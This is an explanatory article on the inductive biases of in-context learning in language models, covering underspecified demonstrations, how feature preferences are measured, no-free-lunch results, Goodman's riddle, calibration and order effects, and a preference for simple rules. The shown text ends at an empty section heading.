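# Inductive biases of in-context learning and the difficulty of overriding strong feature preferences

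## What an inductive bias is, and where in-context learning gets one

In-context learning means using examples or instructions in a language model's prompt to get it to do a task, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). To sort reviews, for example, a user writes out a few reviews, each followed by the right label, then adds an unlabeled review and has the model continue the text. Each input shown with its label is called a demonstration. The practice spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It is easy to try because changing the prompt immediately gives a new classifier, and one model can do many tasks.

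But a few demonstrations rarely determine what the task is. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) used prompts like the one below to study GPT-3.

```
Input: Three hours long, and I would happily have sat through a fourth.
       Every scene in this movie earns its place.              Label: 1
Input: Lovely movie.                                           Label: 1
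Input: We waited an hour for a table, the soup arrived cold,
       and the waiter argued with us over the bill.            Label: 0
Input: Awful pizza.                                            Label: 0
Input: Best noodles in town.                                   Label:
```

Label 1 could mean that the review is positive or that it is about a movie. Sentiment and topic are both features, properties of the input that could determine the label. The demonstrations are underspecified because each feature explains all four labels. The noodle review is a disambiguating example because its label would be 1 by sentiment but 0 by topic. GPT-3 would probably have answered 1, given the strong lean towards sentiment that Si and colleagues measured, but nothing in the prompt makes that the right answer. If the user wants to separate movie reviews from restaurant reviews, topic is the intended feature,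 sentiment is a competing feature, and 1 is wrong.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Si and colleagues treat the model together with its prompt format as a learning algorithm. A learner, in this sense, is a mapping from datasets to functions: it takes a set D of labelled inputs and returns a classifier f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. In-context learning carries out this mapping in an unusual way. A template turns each input into a string such as "Input: … Label:". A label word stands for each class, here simply "1" or "0". The user joins the demonstrations end to end and puts the new input x last, which gives a complete prompt c(D, x). The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the classifier's answer is the class y whose label word v(y) has the highest probability:

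f(x) = argmax over y of p( v(y) | c(D, x) )

The function f exists only as the pattern of answers the model would give if we put each possible review last in the prompt. No step fits f to the data.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. The definition goes back to Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Gordon and desJardins quote it as defining a bias as any basis for choosing among generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Mitchell argued that a learner without a bias, which discards only the rules its data contradict, cannot classify anything it has not already seen.

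Suppose reviews differ only in whether they are positive or negative, about a movie or a restaurant, and long or short. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of review. A rule assigns 1 or 0 to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The four demonstrations in the prompt above cover four of the eight kinds. The other four can each be labeled either way, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the demonstrations. For any unseen kind, such as the short, positive restaurant review, eight of these rules give the label 1 and eight give 0. The split is even because each of the sixteen rules can be paired with another that differs only on that kind, and both fit the demonstrations.

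| Kind of review | Label shown | Sentiment rule | Topic rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, movie, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| positive, movie, short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative, restaurant, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative, restaurant, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| positive, restaurant, long | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| positive, restaurant, short | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative, movie, long | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
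| negative, movie, short | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table lists three of the sixteen. The mixed rule follows sentiment when a review is short and topic when it is long. It fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the others, though it looks strange.

More data would not help the unbiased learner generalize, because each new label tells it only about the kind of review that was labelled. If the noodle review is added with the label 1, eight rules still fit the data, and they split four to four on each of the three kinds still unseen. After seven labelled kinds, two rules remain, and they give opposite labels to the eighth.

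By contrast, a learner that considers only rules that use a single feature starts with six (three features, each in either direction), and the four demonstrations eliminate all but sentiment and topic. The noodle review labelled 1 then rules out topic, leaving only sentiment, which settles the other three open kinds too. But if the user meant "positive, or about a movie", which also fits all five labels, the learner will get every negative movie review wrong.

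That learner's bias excludes some rules, but a bias can also rank them. A program that learns decision trees, for instance, can represent all 256 rules but favours those with small trees. A language model's bias must be closer to a ranking, since Si and colleagues got GPT-3 to follow topic by changing the prompt. The most important part of that bias for this report is feature preference, the tendency to follow one feature rather than another when both predict the demonstrated labels. Si and colleagues call it feature bias.

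### Whether one bias can be best

If every learner needs a bias, one might hope to find the best one. The no-free-lunch theorems rule this out, under an assumption that is easy to overlook. David Wolpert, who proved the original versions in the 1990s, restates them briefly: under a uniform distribution over problems, all learning algorithms perform equally, as Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, puts it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version that fits the case of the reviews. Let f\* be the true rule, let U be the distribution that gives every possible rule equal weight, and let S be any training sample that leaves some inputs out. Then every learner A satisfies

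E over f\* ~ U of [ error of A(S) on the inputs outside S ] = 1/2

The sixteen surviving rules illustrate this. Whatever a learner answers for the four unseen kinds of review, it gets all four right under one of the sixteen rules, three under four of them, two under six, one under four, and none under the remaining one. The average is two out of four, so a learner that always picks sentiment does no better on average than one that tosses a coin. Wolpert's favourite example is the common scientific practice of testing several methods on held-out data and keeping the best. On a uniform average over possible truths, keeping the worst does equally well.

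Almost everyone who objects to the theorem objects to its averaging over all rules with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald review the criticism that this uniform distribution already contains the sceptical conclusion, because weighting all sixteen rules equally assumes that the labels of seen reviews have no bearing on the labels of unseen ones. Nothing could learn under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well. They add that nobody has given a good reason to believe in that distribution, or even a clear account of what a probability over "all possible problems" would be. Wolpert does not claim that the real world is uniform. He uses the uniform case as a mathematical tool, and derives from the same mathematics the more useful result that a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the distribution of problems it meets.

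A weaker statement that doesn't rely on an average still holds despite the criticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. In the review prompt, a learner that prefers either sentiment or topic fails the user who wants the other.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a sufficiently general bias can still cover all the problems anyone cares about. They propose, roughly, a preference for rules with short descriptions, and show that it does well on every problem with enough structure to compress. Wolpert responds that arguments of this type assume a particular prior, and that some learners do suit that prior better than others. They disagree partly about whether "the world has structure" is an assumption worth worrying about.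 For underspecified demonstrations, it hardly matters who is right. A preference for short descriptions would rule out the mixed rule in the table, but sentiment and topic are both simple, so choosing between them requires a bias more specific than simplicity.

### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers faced the same difficulty well before machine learning researchers did. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman supposes that all emeralds examined before some time t are green. He then defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald, examined after t, will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Goodman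 points out that, with a suitable invented predicate, the same observations would support any prediction.

The mixed rule for reviews is built the same way, with length in place of time. Logic alone doesn't justify rejecting such rules as gerrymandered, because whether a property seems to switch at an arbitrary point depends on which words are taken as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains this by defining "bleen" as the reverse of grue, so that it covers things examined before t that are blue and other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". To that speaker, green is the property that switches. The definitions are symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

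Goodman's own solution is to choose the hypothesis with the better entrenched predicate when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions. Some philosophers find this disappointing because it describes how people choose without guaranteeing that they choose well. As a description, it also fits language models. A model trained on human writing has seen people sort reviews into good and bad many times, and has presumably never seen them sorted by sentiment if short and by topic if long. Entrenchment is less helpful for deciding between sentiment and topic, because people sort reviews by both.

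### Where the bias of in-context learning enters

An engineer who trains a new classifier picks a family of functions, starts from random weights, and adjusts the weights until the function fits a few thousand labelled reviews. The classifier's inductive bias lies in the family of functions, the starting point and the method of adjustment. Renaming the labels changes nothing, because they serve only to distinguish the outputs. In-context learning, by contrast, doesn't adjust any weights, and an earlier, much larger training process has already shaped the model's preferences. The labels are also words that appeared in other contexts during that training, so renaming them can change the model's predictions.

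Some of the bias comes from the architecture, the fixed design of the network. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which relate each piece of text to the pieces before it. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this design favours some functions over others. They replaced certain fixed mathematical functions in small transformers with curves tuned to one task, then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On addition and nested modular arithmetic, the altered networks learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. The benefit rarely carried over except to closely related tasks, and many altered networks did worse than standard ones on other tasks. The gains on English text and computer code were small. Standard transformers thus seem to suit language better than arithmetic even before training. But the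 experiment concerns how a network learns during training, and it doesn't directly explain why a trained model would interpret the review prompt by sentiment.

The training text is a more likely source of the bias. A base model is trained only to predict text, usually the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of documents. It treats the review prompt as the beginning of a document, and its answer is a prediction of how such a document would continue. Any pattern in how people label reviews can therefore influence that prediction.

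An instruction-tuned model is trained further on examples of instructions carried out correctly, and often on human ratings of its answers. Most people now use language models in this form. The extra training can change feature preferences. Si and colleagues compared davinci, a base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version. On tasks about pairs of sentences, davinci tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning. They suggest that the tuning may have included similar tasks. But the two versions also differed in their original training text, so the comparison can't show that instruction tuning alone caused the change.

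Finally, the prompt affects which rule the model follows, through its template, its label words and any instruction at the top. These are the only parts of the learner that an ordinary user can alter. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs: the data and an explicit set of rules to consider. Whoever supplies that set supplies the bias. An instruction such as "label each review by its topic" restricts the learner less than such a set does. A standard algorithm cannot return a rule from outside the set it was given. But a language model receives the instruction as more text, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, and its existing preferences still affect the result.

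Si and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can succeed only if the model already has a bias that suits the task or something in the prompt imposes one. In 2023 they attributed this partly to the short prompts that models then accepted, which had room for perhaps sixteen demonstrations. Models now accept far longer prompts, but length alone does not remove the problem. If the demonstrations are a thousand positive movie reviews and a thousand negative restaurant reviews, the labels could still depend on either sentiment or topic. Evidence that both rules predict equally well does not change the prior odds between them.

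### Other effects called bias

An inductive bias is not in itself a fault. The LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* page notes that without one, no conclusions could be drawn from data. This differs from the everyday sense of "bias", which means treating some groups of people unfairly, but an inductive bias can lead to unfair treatment. Suppose that every toxic comment in a prompt mentions one religion and every harmless comment mentions another. If a model then labels new comments by religion, its inductive bias has produced a social bias.

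Two further effects cause more confusion because they appear in the same experiments. Both make the model favour a particular answer, whatever the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented them in GPT-3. The model favoured label words that are common in its training text. In one test with fourteen equally frequent topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". It also favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, and labels that appeared near the end. When three positive demonstrations preceded a single negative one, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move that model's accuracy on movie-review sentiment from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

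A preference for one label can be mistaken for a learned rule. Suppose a model tends to answer "1" whenever it is unsure. It will then label both the positive restaurant reviews and the negative movie reviews 1, just as it would if it had learned the rule "positive, or about a movie".

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They kept the demonstrations but replaced the test input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate the two labels equally likely, but with one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Calibration divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free one, then picks the label with the larger result. With two labels, this raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8% in this example. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

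Calibration does not remove the effect of order. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of the same four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on sentiment classification and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders produced lopsided answers, which is the problem calibration addresses. Calibration raised accuracy, but the spread between orders stayed wide. They also found no order that worked well across models. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model scored 51.6% on the next size down, and across the 24 orders the scores of a small and a large GPT-3 model had a correlation of only 0.05.

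These models are old, and larger ones were already more stable on some tasks, but research on the subject continues. *Order Matters* (2025) cites recent evidence that the order of demonstrations can matter about as much as the choice of them. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) separates biases created by the prompt from those learned in training, because prompt biases change with every new set of demonstrations and take a lot of computation to re-estimate. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a bias that depends on the number of tokens in a label. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (October 2026) extends tests of calibration methods to diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

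Length can also be a property of the input. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) is about models that learn to associate labels with the length of the demonstrated texts. Despite the similar name, this is a case of following a feature, because the answer then varies with the input. To separate the two kinds of effect, Si and colleagues randomly shuffled their demonstrations and calibrated the label words before measuring any feature preference. Given what Lu and colleagues found, calibrating without also averaging over several orders would not have been enough.

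## How a feature preference is defined and measured

A feature preference shows up only on disambiguating examples, so Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on positive restaurant reviews and negative movie reviews.

### The measurement

Call the two features h₁ and h₂. Each is a function that gives every input a 0 or a 1. In the review example, h₁ gives 1 to positive reviews and h₂ gives 1 to movie reviews. The method has three steps:

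1. Pick demonstrations on which the features agree, so that the label is y = h₁(x) = h₂(x) every time, with as many 1s as 0s.
2. Pick test inputs on which they disagree, so that h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). On half of these h₁ gives the 1, and on the other half h₂ does.
3. Put each test input after the demonstrations, record the model's answer f(x), and count how often it agrees with each feature.

The share of agreements with a feature h is its h-accuracy:

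h-accuracy = (1 / |D_test|) × Σ 1[ f(x) = h(x) ]

The sum runs over the test set D_test, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's answer agrees with h and 0 otherwise. Suppose the test set has 1,200 reviews and the model's answer follows sentiment on 960 of them. Then h₁-accuracy is 960/1,200 = 0.8. On the other 240 reviews the answer must follow topic, because there are only two labels and the two features always give different ones. So h₂-accuracy is 0.2, and the two scores always add to 1. "Accuracy" is a little misleading, since neither feature is correct until a user intends it.

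Balancing the test reviews in the second step keeps a bias toward one label from being mistaken for a feature preference. A model that always answers 1 agrees with sentiment on the 600 positive restaurant reviews and with topic on the 600 negative movie reviews, so it scores 0.5 on each feature. If 900 of the 1,200 test reviews were positive restaurant reviews, the same model would score 0.75 for sentiment without preferring it.

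A model can also score 0.5 by guessing at random, or by following the mixed rule from the earlier table (sentiment for short reviews, topic for long ones) when half the test reviews are short. The score compares two features and gives no information about a third.

In the baseline test, Si and colleagues used the label words "0" and "1", because a word such as "positive" would have hinted at sentiment. They also calibrated the labels, which is useful even with a balanced test set, because a bias towards one label pulls every score towards 0.5. If a model always answers 1 on half the inputs of each kind and labels the rest by sentiment, its sentiment score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, even though sentiment is the only feature it uses.

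### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2023 on the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained sixteen demonstrations, eight for each label. For each experiment, they drew three random sets of demonstrations and averaged the results over 1,200 test inputs.

Each of the four tasks paired the dataset's standard label with several competing features. For sentiment, the competing features were the review's source (the film site IMDb or the business-review site Yelp), its length, its final punctuation mark, words in capitals, and the presence of a word such as "food". For toxicity in online comments, they were the group of people mentioned, the comment's length, and words in capitals.

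The other two tasks used pairs of texts. In natural language inference, the model judges whether one sentence implies another. In question answering, it reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. The competing features for these tasks included length and lexical overlap, where every word of the second text also appears in the first. For example, "The nurse thanked the doctor" overlaps completely with "The doctor thanked the nurse" but doesn't follow from it.

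The table gives the percentage of test answers that followed the standard label, averaged over the competing features. The remaining answers followed the competitor.

| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Toxicity | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Natural language inference | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Question answering | 38.2 | 73.4 |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment, and neither showed a clear preference on toxicity. Only on the text pairs did they go opposite ways.

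The averages hide some variation. When sentiment competed with final punctuation, text-davinci-002 followed punctuation on only 0.9% of the test reviews. When sentiment competed with the source of the review (movie or restaurant), davinci split almost evenly, 56.1% to 43.9%, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured sentiment (92.4%). On toxicity, davinci leaned towards capitals (67.6%) and length (63.4%), but its scores for gender, race and religion were all close to even. Its apparent preference for shallow features in natural language inference came mostly from two competitors, the genre of the text (88.5%) and lexical overlap (69.5%). It was nearly even when the competitor was length, and leaned slightly towards the standard label when the competitor was negation words.

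With 1,200 test answers, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 percentage points, so the choice of test reviews probably doesn't explain davinci's 56.1%. The choice of demonstrations is a bigger concern, because there were only three random sets, and Lu and colleagues could change a model's accuracy substantially just by reordering four examples.

### Rules and similarity

Psychologists have long tested children and adults on cases where two features conflict. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned this method into a protocol for machine learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. The protocol is meant to measure which feature a learner prefers and whether it generalizes by a rule or by similarity to the examples it has seen. By their definition, a rule uses the fewest features that explain the labels, while similarity uses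 all of them.

Their illustration uses coloured shapes with invented names. Colour decides the name, and the test item is always a green circle.

| Condition | Called "dax" | Called "fep" | Colour rule | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | dax | undecided |
| Zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle | dax | undecided |

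Cue conflict is the same as underspecified demonstrations, so a learner that uses rules could just as easily pick shape and answer "fep". In the zero-shot condition, every training example is a diamond, so the learner can use only colour.

Partial exposure distinguishes rule learners from similarity learners. With the purple diamond included, diamonds have both labels, so shape cannot explain the labels and a rule learner must use colour. A similarity learner instead compares the green circle with each example. The green circle shares a colour with the green diamond and a shape with the purple circle, but it shares neither with the purple diamond, so that example does not affect the similarity learner's choice.

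The two measures follow directly, with accuracy counted by the true label:

feature preference = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

reliance on similarity = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues applied these measures to a small recurrent network, an older type of language-processing network, which they trained from scratch to classify IMDb reviews by sentiment. The competing feature was whether a review contained the word "film". In cue conflict, the network classified 19.7% of the test reviews correctly, a preference of about −0.3, so it usually followed the word rather than the sentiment. In the zero-shot condition, where no training review contained "film", it got 84% right. With partial exposure, where "film" appeared only in training reviews of one sentiment, it got 30.1% right, so its reliance on similarity was 0.54.

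GPT-3 showed the opposite preference on a similar pair of features. Both versions followed sentiment rather than the presence of a single word on more than 95% of the test reviews. A preference is therefore specific to a learner, and "film" and "food" are not features that are easy to follow in general.

Dasgupta and colleagues test only one combination, the green circle, so a learner that favoured the answer "dax" would look like one that favours colour. Si and colleagues avoid this with a balanced test set, but without a partial-exposure condition, they can't tell whether a model that follows sentiment ignores topic or just gives it less weight.

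Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test with the examples in the prompt. Small transformers trained on artificial data generalized from these examples purely by similarity, splitting their answers evenly between the two labels. When the same kind of network learned the examples in training, it followed a rule instead. A language model with 70 billion parameters, given colour and shape words with nonsense labels, used the informative feature more than similarity alone would predict, but not always. Smaller language models used it less, and one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity. An h-accuracy of 0.8 may therefore come from a model that weighs both features and gives sentiment more weight, rather than from one that has adopted the sentiment rule and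 sometimes makes mistakes.

### The same ambiguous tasks for people and models

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) measures how well people and models work out which feature a task is about, when the intended feature is fixed from the start. Each input is a short sentence built from a template, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The learner must answer X or Y according to one of the two. The tasks use six features, grouped in three pairs.

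Each prompt in the first experiment contained an instruction and one example of each class. The examples alone did not show which feature was intended. The informative version of the instruction named the feature ("Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise"), and the uninformative version replaced the name with "[category withheld]". Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts of each type, and recruited a new person for every prompt so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

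When the category was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected, but people scored 100% when the intended feature was whether the sentence contained "not". Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people but not to models. Averaging over both tasks in a pair would have hidden this preference, because always following negation raises a learner's score on one task and lowers it by the same amount on the other.

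When the instruction named the feature, people answered perfectly on all tasks but one. The large instruction-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, and all the other models did poorly, including davinci and the smaller instruction-tuned models.

The second experiment gave no instructions and up to twenty examples, revealing the correct answer after each guess. Text-davinci-002 clearly outperformed the human participants, who may have grown tired or distracted over twenty questions. All the models did much worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the task and then makes no mistakes. Further training on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks improved davinci a great deal, and it matched text-davinci-002 on the remaining two. Training on similar prompts without the ambiguity gave no improvement.

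Si and colleagues measure a model's tendency to favor one feature over another. Tamkin and colleagues measure how well the model performs the task, so a model with strong preferences could still do well on their test if it gives them up when the examples contradict them.

### Tests on newer models

All these language models are now several generations old. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) ran the cue-conflict test on versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o that accept both images and text. A prompt might present a green cube as a "dax" and a yellow sphere as a "fep", then ask about a yellow cube. In a second test, the prompt gave three identical objects the same name and asked whether the name extended to objects that matched them only in shape or only in colour. In a third, the prompt asked for the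 odd one out in a set with two candidates, one differing in shape and one in colour.

On average the models moderately preferred shape, as people do. The preference was usually stronger when the examples were pictures rather than text, although Claude showed the reverse in the odd-one-out test. In text, the models leaned towards whichever feature the description mentioned first, so they relied less on shape when given "an object that has color red and shape cube" than when the two features were swapped. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first-mentioned feature as the one the writer considers important.

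Word order may help explain a discrepancy with the earlier work by Chan and colleagues, in which a 70-billion-parameter model preferred colour to shape. English normally puts colour first ("a red cube"), and if their descriptions did the same, that could account for part of the preference. Either way, a feature preference measured with one wording of the inputs may not hold with another.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested whether people and models could extend an invented verb, "blorked", to new sentences. People did so from the form of the sentences alone, but the models did so only when they could draw an analogy with the meaning of a real verb. This resembles text-davinci-002's preference for meaning over shallow features. But neither this study nor the one on shape and colour repeats the comparison of sentiment with topic,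 length or punctuation, so the GPT-3 percentages may not hold for current models.

### Preference or inability

When length competed with sentiment, text-davinci-002 followed length on 1.4% of the test reviews. The model may have detected each review's length but given it no weight, or it may have been unable to distinguish reviews under 40 words, the experiment's threshold, from longer ones, and so unable to use length as a rule. The score would be the same either way, because the h-accuracy for length is 100% minus the h-accuracy for sentiment.

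Testing length by itself separates these explanations. The prompt contains sixteen positive movie reviews, with the short ones labeled 1 and the long ones labeled 0, and the model then labels more positive movie reviews. Sentiment and topic never change, so neither can predict the label. If the model scores 95%, it can use length, and the 1.4% reflects a preference. If it scores around 50%, the original result can't be read as a preference against length. The control needs to hold sentiment fixed because a model that always labeled by sentiment would fail on a mix of positive and negative reviews, even if it could judge length perfectly.

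Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Learning Which Features Matter*, a study of RoBERTa, an earlier language model. They trained the model further on each task, which changes its weights, rather than using in-context learning, but the same reasoning applies to both. They first tested each of nine features alone, then set grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", against surface features, such as length. They discarded results from any version of the model that scored below 0.7 on the control for either feature, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length passed the control, but most versions still followed the grammatical feature instead, so RoBERTa's neglect of length was a preference and not an inability to use it. When capitalization was set against a grammatical feature, the model usually followed capitalization.

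Si and colleagues have no such control, but some of their other results partly make up for it. In the toxicity task, when they added a sentence after each demonstration explaining its label by length, text-davinci-002 followed length on 96.4% of the test comments. It could evidently judge length around the 40-word mark, at least when it wrote out the judgement first. Other models can pick up length without such explanations. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* reports that models including Llama 3 8B generally began to do so from about eight demonstrations, sometimes when the classes differed by only about three words on average. The 1.4% therefore probably reflects a preference.

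Lexical overlap is a more doubtful case. In natural language inference, none of the prompt changes that Si and colleagues tried got text-davinci-002 to follow overlap on more than 51.9% of the test pairs. They suspect that this feature is hard for models to recognize.

A model may also fail to follow the standard label because it can't do the task well. The low scores of davinci in natural language inference may reflect poor skill at judging whether one sentence implies another, rather than a preference for shallow features. Even when half the demonstrations contradicted the competing feature, davinci followed the standard label on only 53.2% of the test pairs. The contrast between davinci and text-davinci-002 on this task could therefore be largely a difference in skill.

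Dasgupta and colleagues control for ability, at least for the intended feature. Their zero-shot condition keeps "film" out of all the training reviews, and the network scored 84% there, so it could learn sentiment. Its score of 19.7% in the cue-conflict condition must therefore come from a preference for the word. Later research on images that contradict expectation also controls for ability.

The informative instructions used by Tamkin and colleagues partly check whether a model can recognize a feature. If a model succeeds when told to look for an outdoor location, it can recognize one, but it may fail because it ignored the instruction. They also left out features such as full stops and capital letters, which they thought might be much easier for people to represent than for models. This avoids the problem for their six features, but the omitted features are among those for which a check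 on ability would be most useful.

A model may also recognize a feature only some of the time. If a model relies only on lexical overlap but judges it correctly 70% of the time, its h-accuracy for overlap will be about 0.7, the same as for a model that recognizes overlap perfectly but follows it only 70% of the time. To distinguish the two, researchers must compare each h-accuracy with the model's score on that feature alone.

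## Where feature preferences come from

Text-davinci-002 almost always followed sentiment rather than final punctuation, although GPT-3 can presumably tell a full stop from an exclamation mark. There are three main explanations for such a preference. The model may favour simple rules, it may favour rules that are familiar from its training text, or instruction tuning may have taught it which features people usually ask about. More than one can be true, since a preference might begin in one stage of training and grow in another.

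### A preference for simple rules

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva et al., 2025) trained small transformers on two families of tasks at once, where the complex family contains the simple one. Its main testbed uses Markov chains, which generate random sequences of symbols. The probability of the next symbol depends only on the last symbol in an order-1 chain, and on the last three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores all but the last symbol, so an order-1 sequence never rules out the order-3 family.

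The transformer learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from both families, with new random probabilities for each sequence. Deora and colleagues then tested it on sequences from chains it had never seen. Its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the most recent symbol in order-1 sequences, and the three most recent symbols in order-3 sequences.

In Deora and colleagues' linear-regression testbed, each input is a list of, say, 20 numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them. In the simple family, the last ten weights are zero. Fifteen demonstrations from this family are enough to determine the other ten weights, but if all 20 weights can vary, infinitely many solutions fit. They compared the transformer's answers with the predictions of the ten-weight solution and of the 20-weight solution that has the smallest weights overall. Both solutions reproduce all 15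 labels but usually predict different labels for a new input. The transformer's answers were clearly closer to the ten-weight solution's predictions.

Deora and colleagues explain these results with Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner scores a family of rules by the average probability its rules assign to the observed labels. A flexible family can fit many datasets, but its probabilities must add up to 1, so each dataset gets a small share.

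The eight kinds of review (positive or negative, movie or restaurant, long or short) give a small example. The simple family contains the six rules that use a single feature, and the flexible family contains all 256 rules. Rules within a family have equal weight. The table shows the share of each family that fits the labels as they arrive.

| Labels seen so far | Simple family | Flexible family | Ratio |
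|---|---|---|---|
| the four demonstrations | 2/6 | 16/256 | 5.3 |
| and a short positive restaurant review, labelled 1 | 1/6 | 8/256 | 5.3 |
| and a long positive restaurant review, labelled 1 | 1/6 | 4/256 | 10.7 |
| and a long negative movie review, labelled 0 | 1/6 | 2/256 | 21.3 |

If the two families start out equally probable, the four demonstrations alone raise the probability of the simple family to 16/19, or about 84%. The flexible family also contains the sentiment rule, which fits every label in the table. It ends up less probable because each new label eliminates half of its remaining rules, while the last two labels eliminate none of the simple family's remaining rules. But if the long negative movie review had the label 1, no single-feature rule would fit, and only the flexible family would remain possible.

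For a Markov chain of order s with V symbols and a long sequence X of length T, the corresponding score is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (log-probability of X under the best-fitting chain of order s) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T

An order-s chain over V symbols has V^s (V − 1) free probabilities, and each one adds a penalty of ½ log T, where T is the sequence length. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. In a sequence of 300 symbols, the extra 48 add a penalty of about 137 units of log-probability. On order-1 data, they improve the fit very little, so the simpler chain scores higher. On order-3 data, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T, so the order-3 chain eventually scores higher.

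Deora and colleagues tested whether a full-sized language model behaves similarly by giving GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits, each with a label. The simple rule set the label to the first bit, and the complex rule set it to the majority value of three bits. On strings where the two rules gave different labels, GPT-4's answers matched the first bit when the demonstrations fitted both rules, but agreed more with the majority when the demonstrations fitted only the majority rule.

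This test is weaker evidence than the work on small transformers. It used only 50 prompts per setting, and GPT-4 may have preferred the first-bit rule because copying is very common in text. In the majority condition, the two rules disagreed on every demonstration. Since there were only two possible labels, "give the opposite of the first bit" also fit every demonstration. That rule gives the majority answer on the test string too, so GPT-4 could have given that answer without computing the majority.

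In the small transformers, the preference for simplicity also depended on having simple tasks in the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained a network only on order-3 chains, it still used order-3 statistics for order-1 sequences. Networks trained on both families learned to use order-1 statistics for those sequences, even when order-1 chains made up only a tenth of the training sequences.

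Simplicity also does not easily explain the preference for sentiment over final punctuation. A one-line program can check whether the last character is an exclamation mark, while a program for sentiment needs a large vocabulary and some way of handling phrases like "not bad". A learner that favoured short programs would therefore follow punctuation. Simplicity does not explain a preference between sentiment and topic either. The Bayesian learner in the example would give the noodle review the label 1 with probability one half. The base model davinci was close to that, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured sentiment.

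One reply is to measure a rule's simplicity relative to the features the model already computes. For Goodman's speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" has a longer definition than "grue". Similarly, a model that already computes a review's sentiment might need only a small step to use it as the label. This is plausible, but it means that training determines which rules are simple, so simplicity is no longer an explanation separate from training.

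### How easily a model can use a feature

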